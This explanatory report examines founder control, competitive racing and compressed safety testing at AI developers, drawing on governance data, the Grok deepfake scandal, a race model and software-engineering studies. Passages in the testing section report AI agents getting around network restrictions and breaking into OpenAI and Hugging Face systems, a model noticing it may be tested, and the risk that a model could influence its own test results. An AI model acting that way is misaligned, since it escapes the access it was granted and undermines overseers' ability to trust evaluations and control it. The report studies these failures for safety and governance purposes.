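Research on workplace injuries comes closer to safety. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024) reports that after boards became more independent, the probability that a company's site broke federal workplace safety rules fell by 17% relative to the average. Zhang (2025), in a doctoral thesis, linked distracted shareholders to more injuries, especially at companies with weak governance. Both results suggest that outside checks help, but neither study compared founder-controlled companies with others. Zhang also found that injuries reduce productivity and company value, which gives independent directors a financial reason to prevent them. Directors have less reason to prevent harm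 that costs the company nothing.

### Founders' powers at four developers

The founders of the large AI developers hold power in different ways.

| Developer | Founder's power | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes | He would lose the majority if he sold too many shares |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have about half the votes | Neither has a majority alone |
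| SpaceX, with xAI | Elon Musk has more than 80% of the votes and can choose the whole board | His own stake of about 42% falls in value if the company does badly |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati reportedly has a veto over major board decisions | The company may need new investors |

In 2016, Zuckerberg had to keep at least 12.8% of the equity in Facebook (now Meta) to hold a majority of the votes. The company approved a plan that would have lowered that minimum to about 4.3%, and his own votes carried it. Other shareholders could not outvote him, but the company dropped the plan in September 2017 after they sued, as Bebchuk and Kastiel recount.

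Page and Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet in 2019, so they do not normally decide on releases, though they can replace the people who do. They need to agree with each other to use their full power, as do Anthropic's seven founders, who share 50.1% of the votes. This means either a cautious founder or a reckless one could hold back the others.

Musk can make decisions at SpaceX without anyone else's agreement. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), his shares carry ten votes each, and holders of those shares, voting as a separate class, elect a majority of the board. Musk is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. SpaceX told investors it would use Nasdaq's exemptions for "controlled companies", which do not need a majority of independent directors.

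Musk's large stake makes him unlike the controllers Bebchuk and Kastiel worry about most, who own only a small share of their companies. At SpaceX's $1.77 trillion listing valuation, a 1% fall would have cost him about $7.4 billion. His stake gives him a strong financial reason to avoid mistakes that hurt SpaceX, but none to avoid harm that SpaceX doesn't pay for.

Musk has also linked control to a dangerous technology. He said in 2025 that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" at Tesla, where he lacks high-vote shares, if shareholders could then remove him. Adams and Ferreira quote the remark as part of his case for more control. A founder might sincerely want to keep such machines out of less careful hands, but accepting this argument would require everyone else to trust one person permanently.

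Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, obtained power over the board itself. The Information reported that when Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion, she received essentially a full veto over decisions such as accepting a takeover offer, firing executives and approving their pay. Lawyers told the publication that this degree of control was unprecedented but might be becoming more common. One investor had recently seen a similar arrangement at a defence AI start-up.

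The veto weakens an independent director's tie-breaking vote. If directors wanted to dismiss an executive who had ignored a failed safety test, Murati could stop them. She could also protect an executive whom investors wanted to dismiss for being too cautious, or block a sale to a careless buyer. The Information's examples of what the veto covers do not include releasing a model.

Founders can also have influence beyond their formal powers. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that some chief executives dominate their boards because people think nobody else could run the company as well. Sam Altman had no voting majority at OpenAI, yet he returned as chief executive five days after the board dismissed him.

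### The limits on Grok's images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to remove the clothes from a photograph of a real person. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an analysis that found about 6,700 such images an hour. Some showed children, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

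xAI ran both Grok and X at the time and had not yet merged with SpaceX. Its managers had reason to expect the problem. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, which draws on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees, describes a company that ignored internal warnings. Safety teams at X had repeatedly told management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. In November, X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, according to reporting by The Information that KEYT cites.

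The evidence about Musk's own role is weaker. An insider quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out* said Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on explicit content. Several senior members of xAI's small safety team left around the same time. Former employees may have grievances, and one person's account of Musk's mood does not show that he set the limits himself. The warnings are better evidence, because they mean the company can't blame the failure on ignorance.

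The company's own account changed little. xAI answered journalists with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies", and X said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's rules already prohibited the sexualisation of children, as Ashraf (2026) notes in *Grok Attributes Surge In Sexual Images To Lapse In Safeguards*. Grok generated a post on X that attributed the images to "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. News outlets quoted the post as an admission, but Grok's output is poor evidence of how xAI made its decisions.

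By 9 January, xAI had restricted Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. Lawmakers and victims called this "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). Lawfare criticised Musk for charging for the tool instead of taking it offline until it was fixed, and noted that he responded to complaints by posting pictures of himself in a bikini.

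Some of the delay may have had technical causes. The researcher Riana Pfefferkorn said in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that users keep finding ways around safeguards, even when a company tries in good faith to stop them. She also thought xAI had been adding safeguards gradually in response to pressure from regulators and the public. The difficulty of building good filters does not explain why xAI left the tool running while it built them.

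The case fits both theories of founder control. Musk and xAI had promoted Grok as less restrained than its competitors, which is a vision in Goshen and Hamdani's sense, and he could pursue it despite his staff's objections. The people in the photographs suffered much of the harm, which a theory about founders and shareholders does not account for. As Bebchuk and Kastiel would predict, nobody inside the company with the power to overrule Musk stepped in.

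Founder control was probably not the only cause. xAI wanted more users, as any competitor would. Researchers also found sexualised videos of what appeared to be minors on TikTok and on Sora, the video app of OpenAI, whose chief executive has no voting majority. Musk's control explains the slow and dismissive response better than the original weakness. An independent board could have ordered xAI to switch the tool off, although it might not have.

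Most of the pressure came from outside the company. The British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January and could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case in October. The European Commission opened its own investigation, and an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in December.

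IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on 12 June that Grok was still hosting these images months after xAI had promised to fix the problem. That same month, investors bought shares in SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, when it listed on the stock market. Most of them were probably investing in its rocket and satellite businesses, but the scandal had not stopped them from giving Musk more capital, with almost no one else having a say in how he used it.

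## What do short development timelines do to safety testing?

A fixed release date can cut testing short even when no investor or founder asks for it. How much this matters depends on which testing steps the developer can speed up.

### Where the weeks go before a release

The developer's staff first test the model for dangerous abilities, and outside testers then look for dangers the staff missed. The developer fixes the problems either group finds, retests the model and writes the system card. Some of this work can overlap, but each flaw has to be found before it can be fixed, and fixed before the fix can be tested.

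Spending more money speeds up ability tests the most, because a developer can rent enough computers to run thousands of automated tasks at once and have another model grade the answers. It speeds up outside testing much less, because each tester needs time to learn how a model behaves, no matter how many testers are hired. Some studies are slow by nature, such as those in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help.

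Suppose Larkfield, the invented start-up, spends heavily to speed up its testing.

| Step | Days before | Days after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability tests | 15 | 3 |
| Outside testing | 20 | 15 |
| Fixing | 10 | 7 |
| Retesting | 10 | 2 |
| Writing the system card | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 29 |

Larkfield's own tests now run five times as fast, but the whole process still takes almost half as long as before. If the retest shows a fix has failed, another round of fixing and retesting adds nine days. With a release date 30 days away, Larkfield would have to postpone the release or skip the second round. It could also have sent the outside testers an unfinished version so they could start earlier, but then the system card would describe tests of a model that customers never use.

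### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models why developers might skip precautions they know to be worthwhile. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

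A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a competitor's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds the competitor winning. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth almost *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The team that is behind will therefore cut its precautions and overtake if

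*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (*d*/*e*), up to a maximum of 1, which means complete safety. This is the safest the leader can be while staying in front.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. The other team could then overtake by reducing its own safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3, so the other team gains nothing by overtaking.

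The lead is partly luck, so Armstrong and colleagues also drew each team's capability at random and averaged over many possible races. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
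| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row, mainly because the top two are likely to be closer together or because each team is less likely to win with full precautions. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability varies much more widely. If capability ranges from 0 to 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

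In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is barely ahead or barely behind has a reason to cut precautions. This result concerns information about capability rather than safety, but a system card contains both. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and agree to slow down.

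The percentages are not forecasts, because the model simplifies the competition between developers. It has a single race with a single winner, whereas real developers release one AI system after another, learn from each, and can earn a great deal in second place. In the model, precautions only slow a team down; they never attract customers or staff, and no regulator or court punishes a team for omitting them. All teams feel the same enmity, and none can buy more capability during the race. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several of these simplifications, including that enmity is equal and that teams do not react to each other gradually over time.

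The model does make one prediction that outsiders can compare with events: a developer should take fewer precautions when its lead shrinks.

### How long developers have tested their models

GPT-4 is the usual point of comparison. When OpenAI released it in March 2023, the company said it had spent six months making the model safer. Later releases came faster, and most of what outsiders know about their testing comes from documents that include dates or from anonymous sources.

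The best-known anonymous account of rushed testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. One unnamed person said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. An unnamed member of the testing team agreed that the schedule had been too tight but said the team had completed the tests. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

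OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, describes a longer period of a different kind of testing. More than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of the model from early March until late June. They had about ten weeks before the release and continued for about six weeks after it, partly because OpenAI had not yet released the new voice features. The two accounts are compatible, because outsiders could have spent months looking for faults in early versions while staff had only a week for the formal tests on a late one.

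A year later, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) cited eight people familiar with the company's testing, who said that staff and outside groups now had days for work that had once taken months, and that some testers had less than a week before the release of its o3 model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

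An April 2025 report on o3 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, supports part of the newspaper's account. METR received access three weeks before the release and described its work as preliminary, in part because of the short time. Three weeks is longer than the "days" the newspaper reported but far shorter than six months. Automation may have made a week in 2025 as productive as a month in 2023, but neither the testers nor OpenAI has shown this with figures.

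The clearest 2026 document on how short timelines affect testing is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, received one version of the model on 24 January and another two days later. Apollo saw no serious misbehaviour, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, twelve days after Apollo received the first version.

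According to the same system card, time pressure led Anthropic's staff to use the model to help repair the software that tested it. They acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could influence its own test results this way. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this.

Testing can also be dangerous before a model is released. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A later release date would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to investigate.

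Anthropic then scanned about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three similar incidents, and later a fourth. Its models had reached the internet and gained access to the systems of real organisations. Automation made it possible to search so many records, but Anthropic ran the search only after OpenAI had disclosed what to look for.

These cases show that testers often had less time than they wanted and that companies seldom publish enough for outsiders to check, but none proves that a longer test would have changed a decision to release. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every developer publish how long it took to build a system and how long it took to check it. A developer could do this alone, and it would reveal little about the model's abilities. The figures would need a common definition, though, or a company could count months of tests on early versions as time spent checking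 the final one.

### What safety frameworks allow when competitors are less careful

Developers' own safety rules take rivals' AI development into account. Anthropic's first safety framework, in September 2023, promised to pause training if a model's abilities became too dangerous for the company's safeguards. It allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe.

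The October 2024 version widened the exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its model would add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others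 adopted similar ones.

The argument for these clauses is reasonable when the danger is misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model without safeguards, so if one is already available, a second may add little danger unless it is cheaper, more capable or easier to find. The argument is much weaker when the danger is a model escaping its developer's control, because one developer's carelessness doesn't make another's model safer. If two developers each run an independent 1% risk of an escape, the chance of at least one is almost 2%.

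OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a competitor limits a race to the bottom, because two companies that both kept it could not keep undercutting each other. However, a third company with no such rule could still lower the minimum for both. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable, often from incomplete public evidence.

In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The third major version of its framework separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In return, Anthropic promised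 to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals.

TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This condition closely resembles the race model, in which a team with a larger lead can take more precautions. But it gives the company little reason to delay when several developers are level, which is when the danger is greatest in the model.

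Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that the change suggested Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk had not kept up with the models. He welcomed the added transparency but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Critics can fairly call the revision a retreat, but it may also have made the policy more honest if Anthropic would never have kept the original promise under pressure.

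### The call to pace the frontier

More than 1,100 employees of the developers described the same pressure in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement they signed by name in July 2026. They warned that AI research might soon become largely automatic and advance faster than people's ability to control the results. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this acceleration, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it. Because the signatories included Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the statement is better evidence of how insiders see the race than an anonymous complaint would be.

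On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time.

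Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. At the time, Anthropic committed only to the first step.

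The other leaders replied within hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman and Musk backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also committed OpenAI to the first step, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, their call was just a bid for favourable regulation or an election stunt.

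In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thought Amodei was right about commercial incentives but wrong to believe that his company's interests could align with his moral concerns. Karpf observed that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's listing. He also noted that bank supervisors, whom Amodei had compared to the outside evaluators, are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

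Anthropic slowed down on its own in November, although Mowshowitz had concluded from its S-1 a month earlier that it would not. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the main purpose was to gain time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

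Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is the best evidence so far that a developer can accept a delay without an agreement. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, six weeks uses up half the lead. But part of the delay also served Anthropic's commercial interests, since a thief who stole the model could give the whole lead to someone else.

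Investors did not obviously object. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading on the day it announced the delay. We can't separate the effect of the delay from that of other news using one morning's trading. The rise is evidence against the idea that any announced delay must hurt the share price, but Anthropic announced this one only after it had finished raising money.

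Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model more capable than any before it. During that time, the company will not use the model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked the difference to investors' pressure to release models quickly. That is the reporter's interpretation, and pressure from competitors would explain the difference equally well. Amodei called the shorter period an experiment that Anthropic might extend.

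The two-week wait is meant to slow the process by which each model helps to build the next. It does not require a later release, because Anthropic could spend the two weeks on testing it would have done anyway.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait for each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on an uncertain forecast, but both are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

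Other critics wanted much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop instead of slowing down slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but thought making the risk very small would take many years. No American developer is that far ahead of China, so Lifland concluded that an international agreement was probably necessary.

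In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He also disputed the race model's assumption that safety only holds a developer back. When candidates chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies then became more interested in the practice. This is a plausible account of how a practice spreads, but it comes from the chief executive of the company that benefits, and the mechanism works best for practices that take little time.

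Pachocki had meanwhile suggested a way for developers to slow down together without a formal treaty. Each would adopt "common limits" on its models and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One proposed measure was pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, and Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

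Loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength, but it doesn't capture the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models far more capable. Kaplan supported shared measures but warned that a complete system would need to address the drawbacks of loss.

In the exchange, two close competitors also told each other, and everyone else, more about how capable their models are. The race model predicts that, without an agreement, this could encourage both to cut precautions. If they agree on limits, each will need capability figures to check that the other is keeping its promise.

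## What does software development show about release pressure and defects?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether another month of testing would have changed an AI developer's decision to release. Ordinary software is easier to study, because companies have shipped it under deadlines for decades and often keep records of its bugs. Economists have also modelled why programmers cut corners and why a company might knowingly sell a flawed product.

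### Why programmers hide shortcuts

*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) models programmers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. A programmer who can't finish on time can either admit the delay or take a shortcut the manager won't notice, such as skipping a check. Later failures are hard to trace to one person's decision, so the shortcut carries little personal risk.

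Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, describe the model as a game between two programmers with the same manager. Each has a probability *p* of facing an impossible deadline and doesn't know whether the other has one. A programmer who admits a delay while the other appears to be on time pays a career penalty *C*. A shortcut by either one costs both of them *Q*, because poor quality damages the company's reputation. (If both take shortcuts, each loses somewhat more than *Q*, but less than *C*.)

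Suppose the other programmer always admits delays. Honesty then hurts only when the other had a realistic deadline, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, so it costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average. A shortcut costs *Q*. Honesty is therefore the better choice if

(1 − *p*)*C* < *Q*, which simplifies to *p* > 1 − *Q*/*C*.

If *C* is 4 and *Q* is 2, the threshold is 50%. Everyone with an impossible deadline takes a shortcut below that threshold, but above it people miss deadlines so often that a delay no longer looks bad, and shortcuts can disappear. Austin concluded that managers could eliminate shortcuts by setting aggressive deadlines, and that adding slack to a schedule doesn't always preserve quality. A manager could also punish lateness less, since reducing *C* from 4 to 2 would lower the threshold to zero.

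But honesty above the threshold depends on the programmers trusting each other. A programmer who expects the other to take shortcuts will take them too, to avoid being the only one who looks late.

Basten and colleagues ran the first experiments on the model, with German students, and set the penalties so that the threshold was 50%. In the first experiment, 48 students chose between abstract options. In the second, 124 students did small web programming tasks. The last column below shows shortcuts as a share of all tasks, including those with realistic deadlines.

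| Experiment | Chance of an impossible deadline | Students facing one who chose quality over the deadline | Shortcuts as a share of all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract choices | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| | 60% | 58% | 25% |
| | 75% | 56% | 33% |
| | 90% | 79% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 43% | 26% |
| | 50% | 55% | 24% |
| | 70% | 63% | 27% |
| | 90% | 60% | 36% |

Basten and colleagues emphasise that students were more honest when impossible deadlines were common, as Austin predicted. But the students also faced more of these deadlines, and in the programming experiment, shortcuts were most common when 90% of the deadlines were impossible. The aggressive schedule therefore produced the worst work overall. The experiments are much stronger evidence for Austin's explanation of why people hide shortcuts than for his remedy.

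### Selling first and fixing later

A company may also release a flawed product deliberately. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a seller that chooses when to release its software and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, so a seller with a large market has more reason to release early and patch later.

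For example, a hypothetical seller would lose $5 per customer in sales if it waited three months to remove a flaw. If it released now, it would spend $10 million on a patch and lose $1 per customer in refunds before the patch was ready. With one million customers, waiting costs $5 million and releasing early costs $11 million, so the seller waits. With ten million customers, waiting costs $50 million and releasing early costs $20 million, so it releases early. The two options cost the same at 2.5 million customers.

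Early release isn't necessarily bad for the public. Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, probably because it doesn't receive all the value customers would get from using the product sooner. When two companies compete, the one with the more valuable product releases earlier than a monopolist would and with more bugs, but it also spends more on patches.

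The case for early release depends on who the flaw harms. Suppose that in the larger market the flaw also does $6 of harm per customer to other people before the patch arrives. Early release then costs $80 million in total, compared with $50 million for waiting. The seller still releases early because it pays only $20 million of that. Waiting would be better for society unless getting the product three months sooner was worth more than $3 to each customer, beyond the price they pay.

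### Deadlines and quality in practice

In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) reviewed 102 papers and concluded that people under time pressure usually work faster but produce lower quality. Nine papers with statistical tests pointed to lower quality and three to higher quality. Chance could easily explain the results of two of those three, though at least one of the nine also had weak evidence.

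Some of the effects were large. In software projects spread over several sites, the expected number of defects was 47% higher at the highest level of time pressure than at the lowest. At a telecoms company, staff named time pressure as the root cause of 40% of defects, including 70% of faulty algorithms but only 17% of missing or wrong functions. This fits Austin's model, since a manager can spot a missing function more easily than a poor algorithm.

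Kuutila and colleagues also cite a study of eight failed projects. In six of them, overly aggressive delivery dates led teams to omit quality checks. Interviews with developers elsewhere suggest that they drop code reviews, tests of individual components and documentation first.

Shortcuts can also make later work more expensive, which programmers call technical debt. At another telecoms company, each team protected its own budget, so nobody paid for a company-wide solution to a technical problem. At least 12 teams adopted the same cheap patch instead.

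The case in the review that most resembles an AI developer is an Internet start-up that researchers observed for 19 months. It grew from four students into a $125 million company and then went bankrupt. Fast decisions helped it grow at first, and managers then deliberately created a sense of emergency to make decisions even faster. Eventually the people in charge ignored valid objections because they cared more about deciding quickly than correctly. Many Internet companies failed in those years, so haste may not have caused the bankruptcy, but the study shows how growth can weaken internal criticism without anyone intending it.

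Short deadlines are not always harmful. In one experiment, testers under time pressure each found fewer defects but more per hour. For the same total effort, several hurried testers working separately could have found 71% more defects than unhurried ones. An AI developer with only a week might therefore do better with many independent testers than with a few, although this would not uncover dangers that take months of work to find.

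Extra time can help too, despite Austin's doubts about slack. A large software company added buffer periods in which programmers stopped writing code and had no assigned tasks. The teams that used these periods kept to their schedules better and met their release dates.

### Small, frequent releases

Until 2011, Mozilla released a major version of its Firefox browser about once a year. It then began releasing one every six weeks, partly because it was losing users to Google's Chrome. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) compared crash and bug reports from before and after the change.

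They found no significant difference in bugs reported per day after release, or in crashes per day. But Firefox crashed sooner, typically after running for six minutes, compared with eleven before the change. Earlier, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, had found that the median time to fix a bug fell from 16 days to 6. However, Mozilla fixed a smaller share of the bugs it found during testing and left harder ones for later versions.

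Mozilla released a new version every six weeks, but each version spent at least 18 weeks passing through three groups of testers, with roughly 100,000, one million and ten million people, before it reached the public. If a feature wasn't ready, Mozilla switched it off and tried again in the next version, so programmers had less reason to rush. *Rapid releases and crashes*, an account from inside the project, gives similar reasons for the stable crash rate, which was 1.6 per 100 daily users just before the six-week schedule began and 1.4 and 1.6 in the next two versions.

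Firefox is only one product, and Mozilla was also working to reduce crashes and memory use at the time. With so few versions to compare, Khomh and colleagues could also have missed a moderate change in quality. Still, *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) cites research with a similar result for Eclipse, an open-source set of programming tools. Its developers sorted and fixed bugs faster after it moved from yearly to quarterly releases.

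The Firefox results are compatible with the evidence on deadlines because Mozilla fixed the date but not the contents of each release. A team that must deliver a fixed list of features by a fixed date has to cut quality unless it can add people or work longer hours.

### Faster programming with AI

AI coding tools have sped up software development enough to test whether quality checks can keep up. DORA, a Google research programme, surveys programmers about throughput (how quickly and how often they deliver changes) and instability (how often those changes fail or need urgent repair). In 2024, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to *DORA's middle is collapsing. AI is the accelerant*.

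A year later, throughput had improved but stability had not. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) is based on almost 5,000 survey responses. RedMonk (2025) noted that people who used AI more reported both faster delivery and more instability. The responses are self-reported, and the survey can't prove that AI caused the difference. DORA's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget that the order of events was no surprise, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

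A small rise in the failure rate matters more when the number of changes is also rising. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) reports that in DORA's 2026 model of the financial return on AI tools, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%. At those rates, a company that doubled its output from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 would go from 50 failures a month to 120. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company responded by changing its testing and its capacity to undo faulty releases.

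Data from companies' own systems are less consistent. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes the firm's 2026 figures from 22,000 developers, which link AI use to 54% more bugs per developer and a more than fivefold increase in the time changes spend in review. But *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that success rates across 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026 had recovered from a five-year low. Most teams were still not delivering faster, because reviewing and combining changes had not become much easier. Both firms sell tools to software teams, so they benefit when customers worry about these problems.

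The recovery suggests that companies can adapt their checks to faster work, though not immediately. DORA's advice resembles Mozilla's practice. Sev (2026) summarises that advice in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* as working in small batches and keeping a reliable way to undo changes.

### How far the comparison applies to AI models

A developer that hosts its own model can repair it even more easily than Mozilla could repair Firefox. Because it runs every copy, it can give all users a new filter at once and restore the previous version if something goes wrong. *Patching the Cloud* notes that companies that host their software also bear a larger share of the cost of defects than those whose customers run it themselves. This gives them a reason to fix defects, though not necessarily those that hurt only outsiders.

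Published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are much harder to fix because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them, whatever the developer does next. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. According to August, Dao and Kim, Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack hit more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the patch. Most of those owners would presumably have wanted the protection, whereas someone who plans to misuse a model has a reason to keep the unsafe version.

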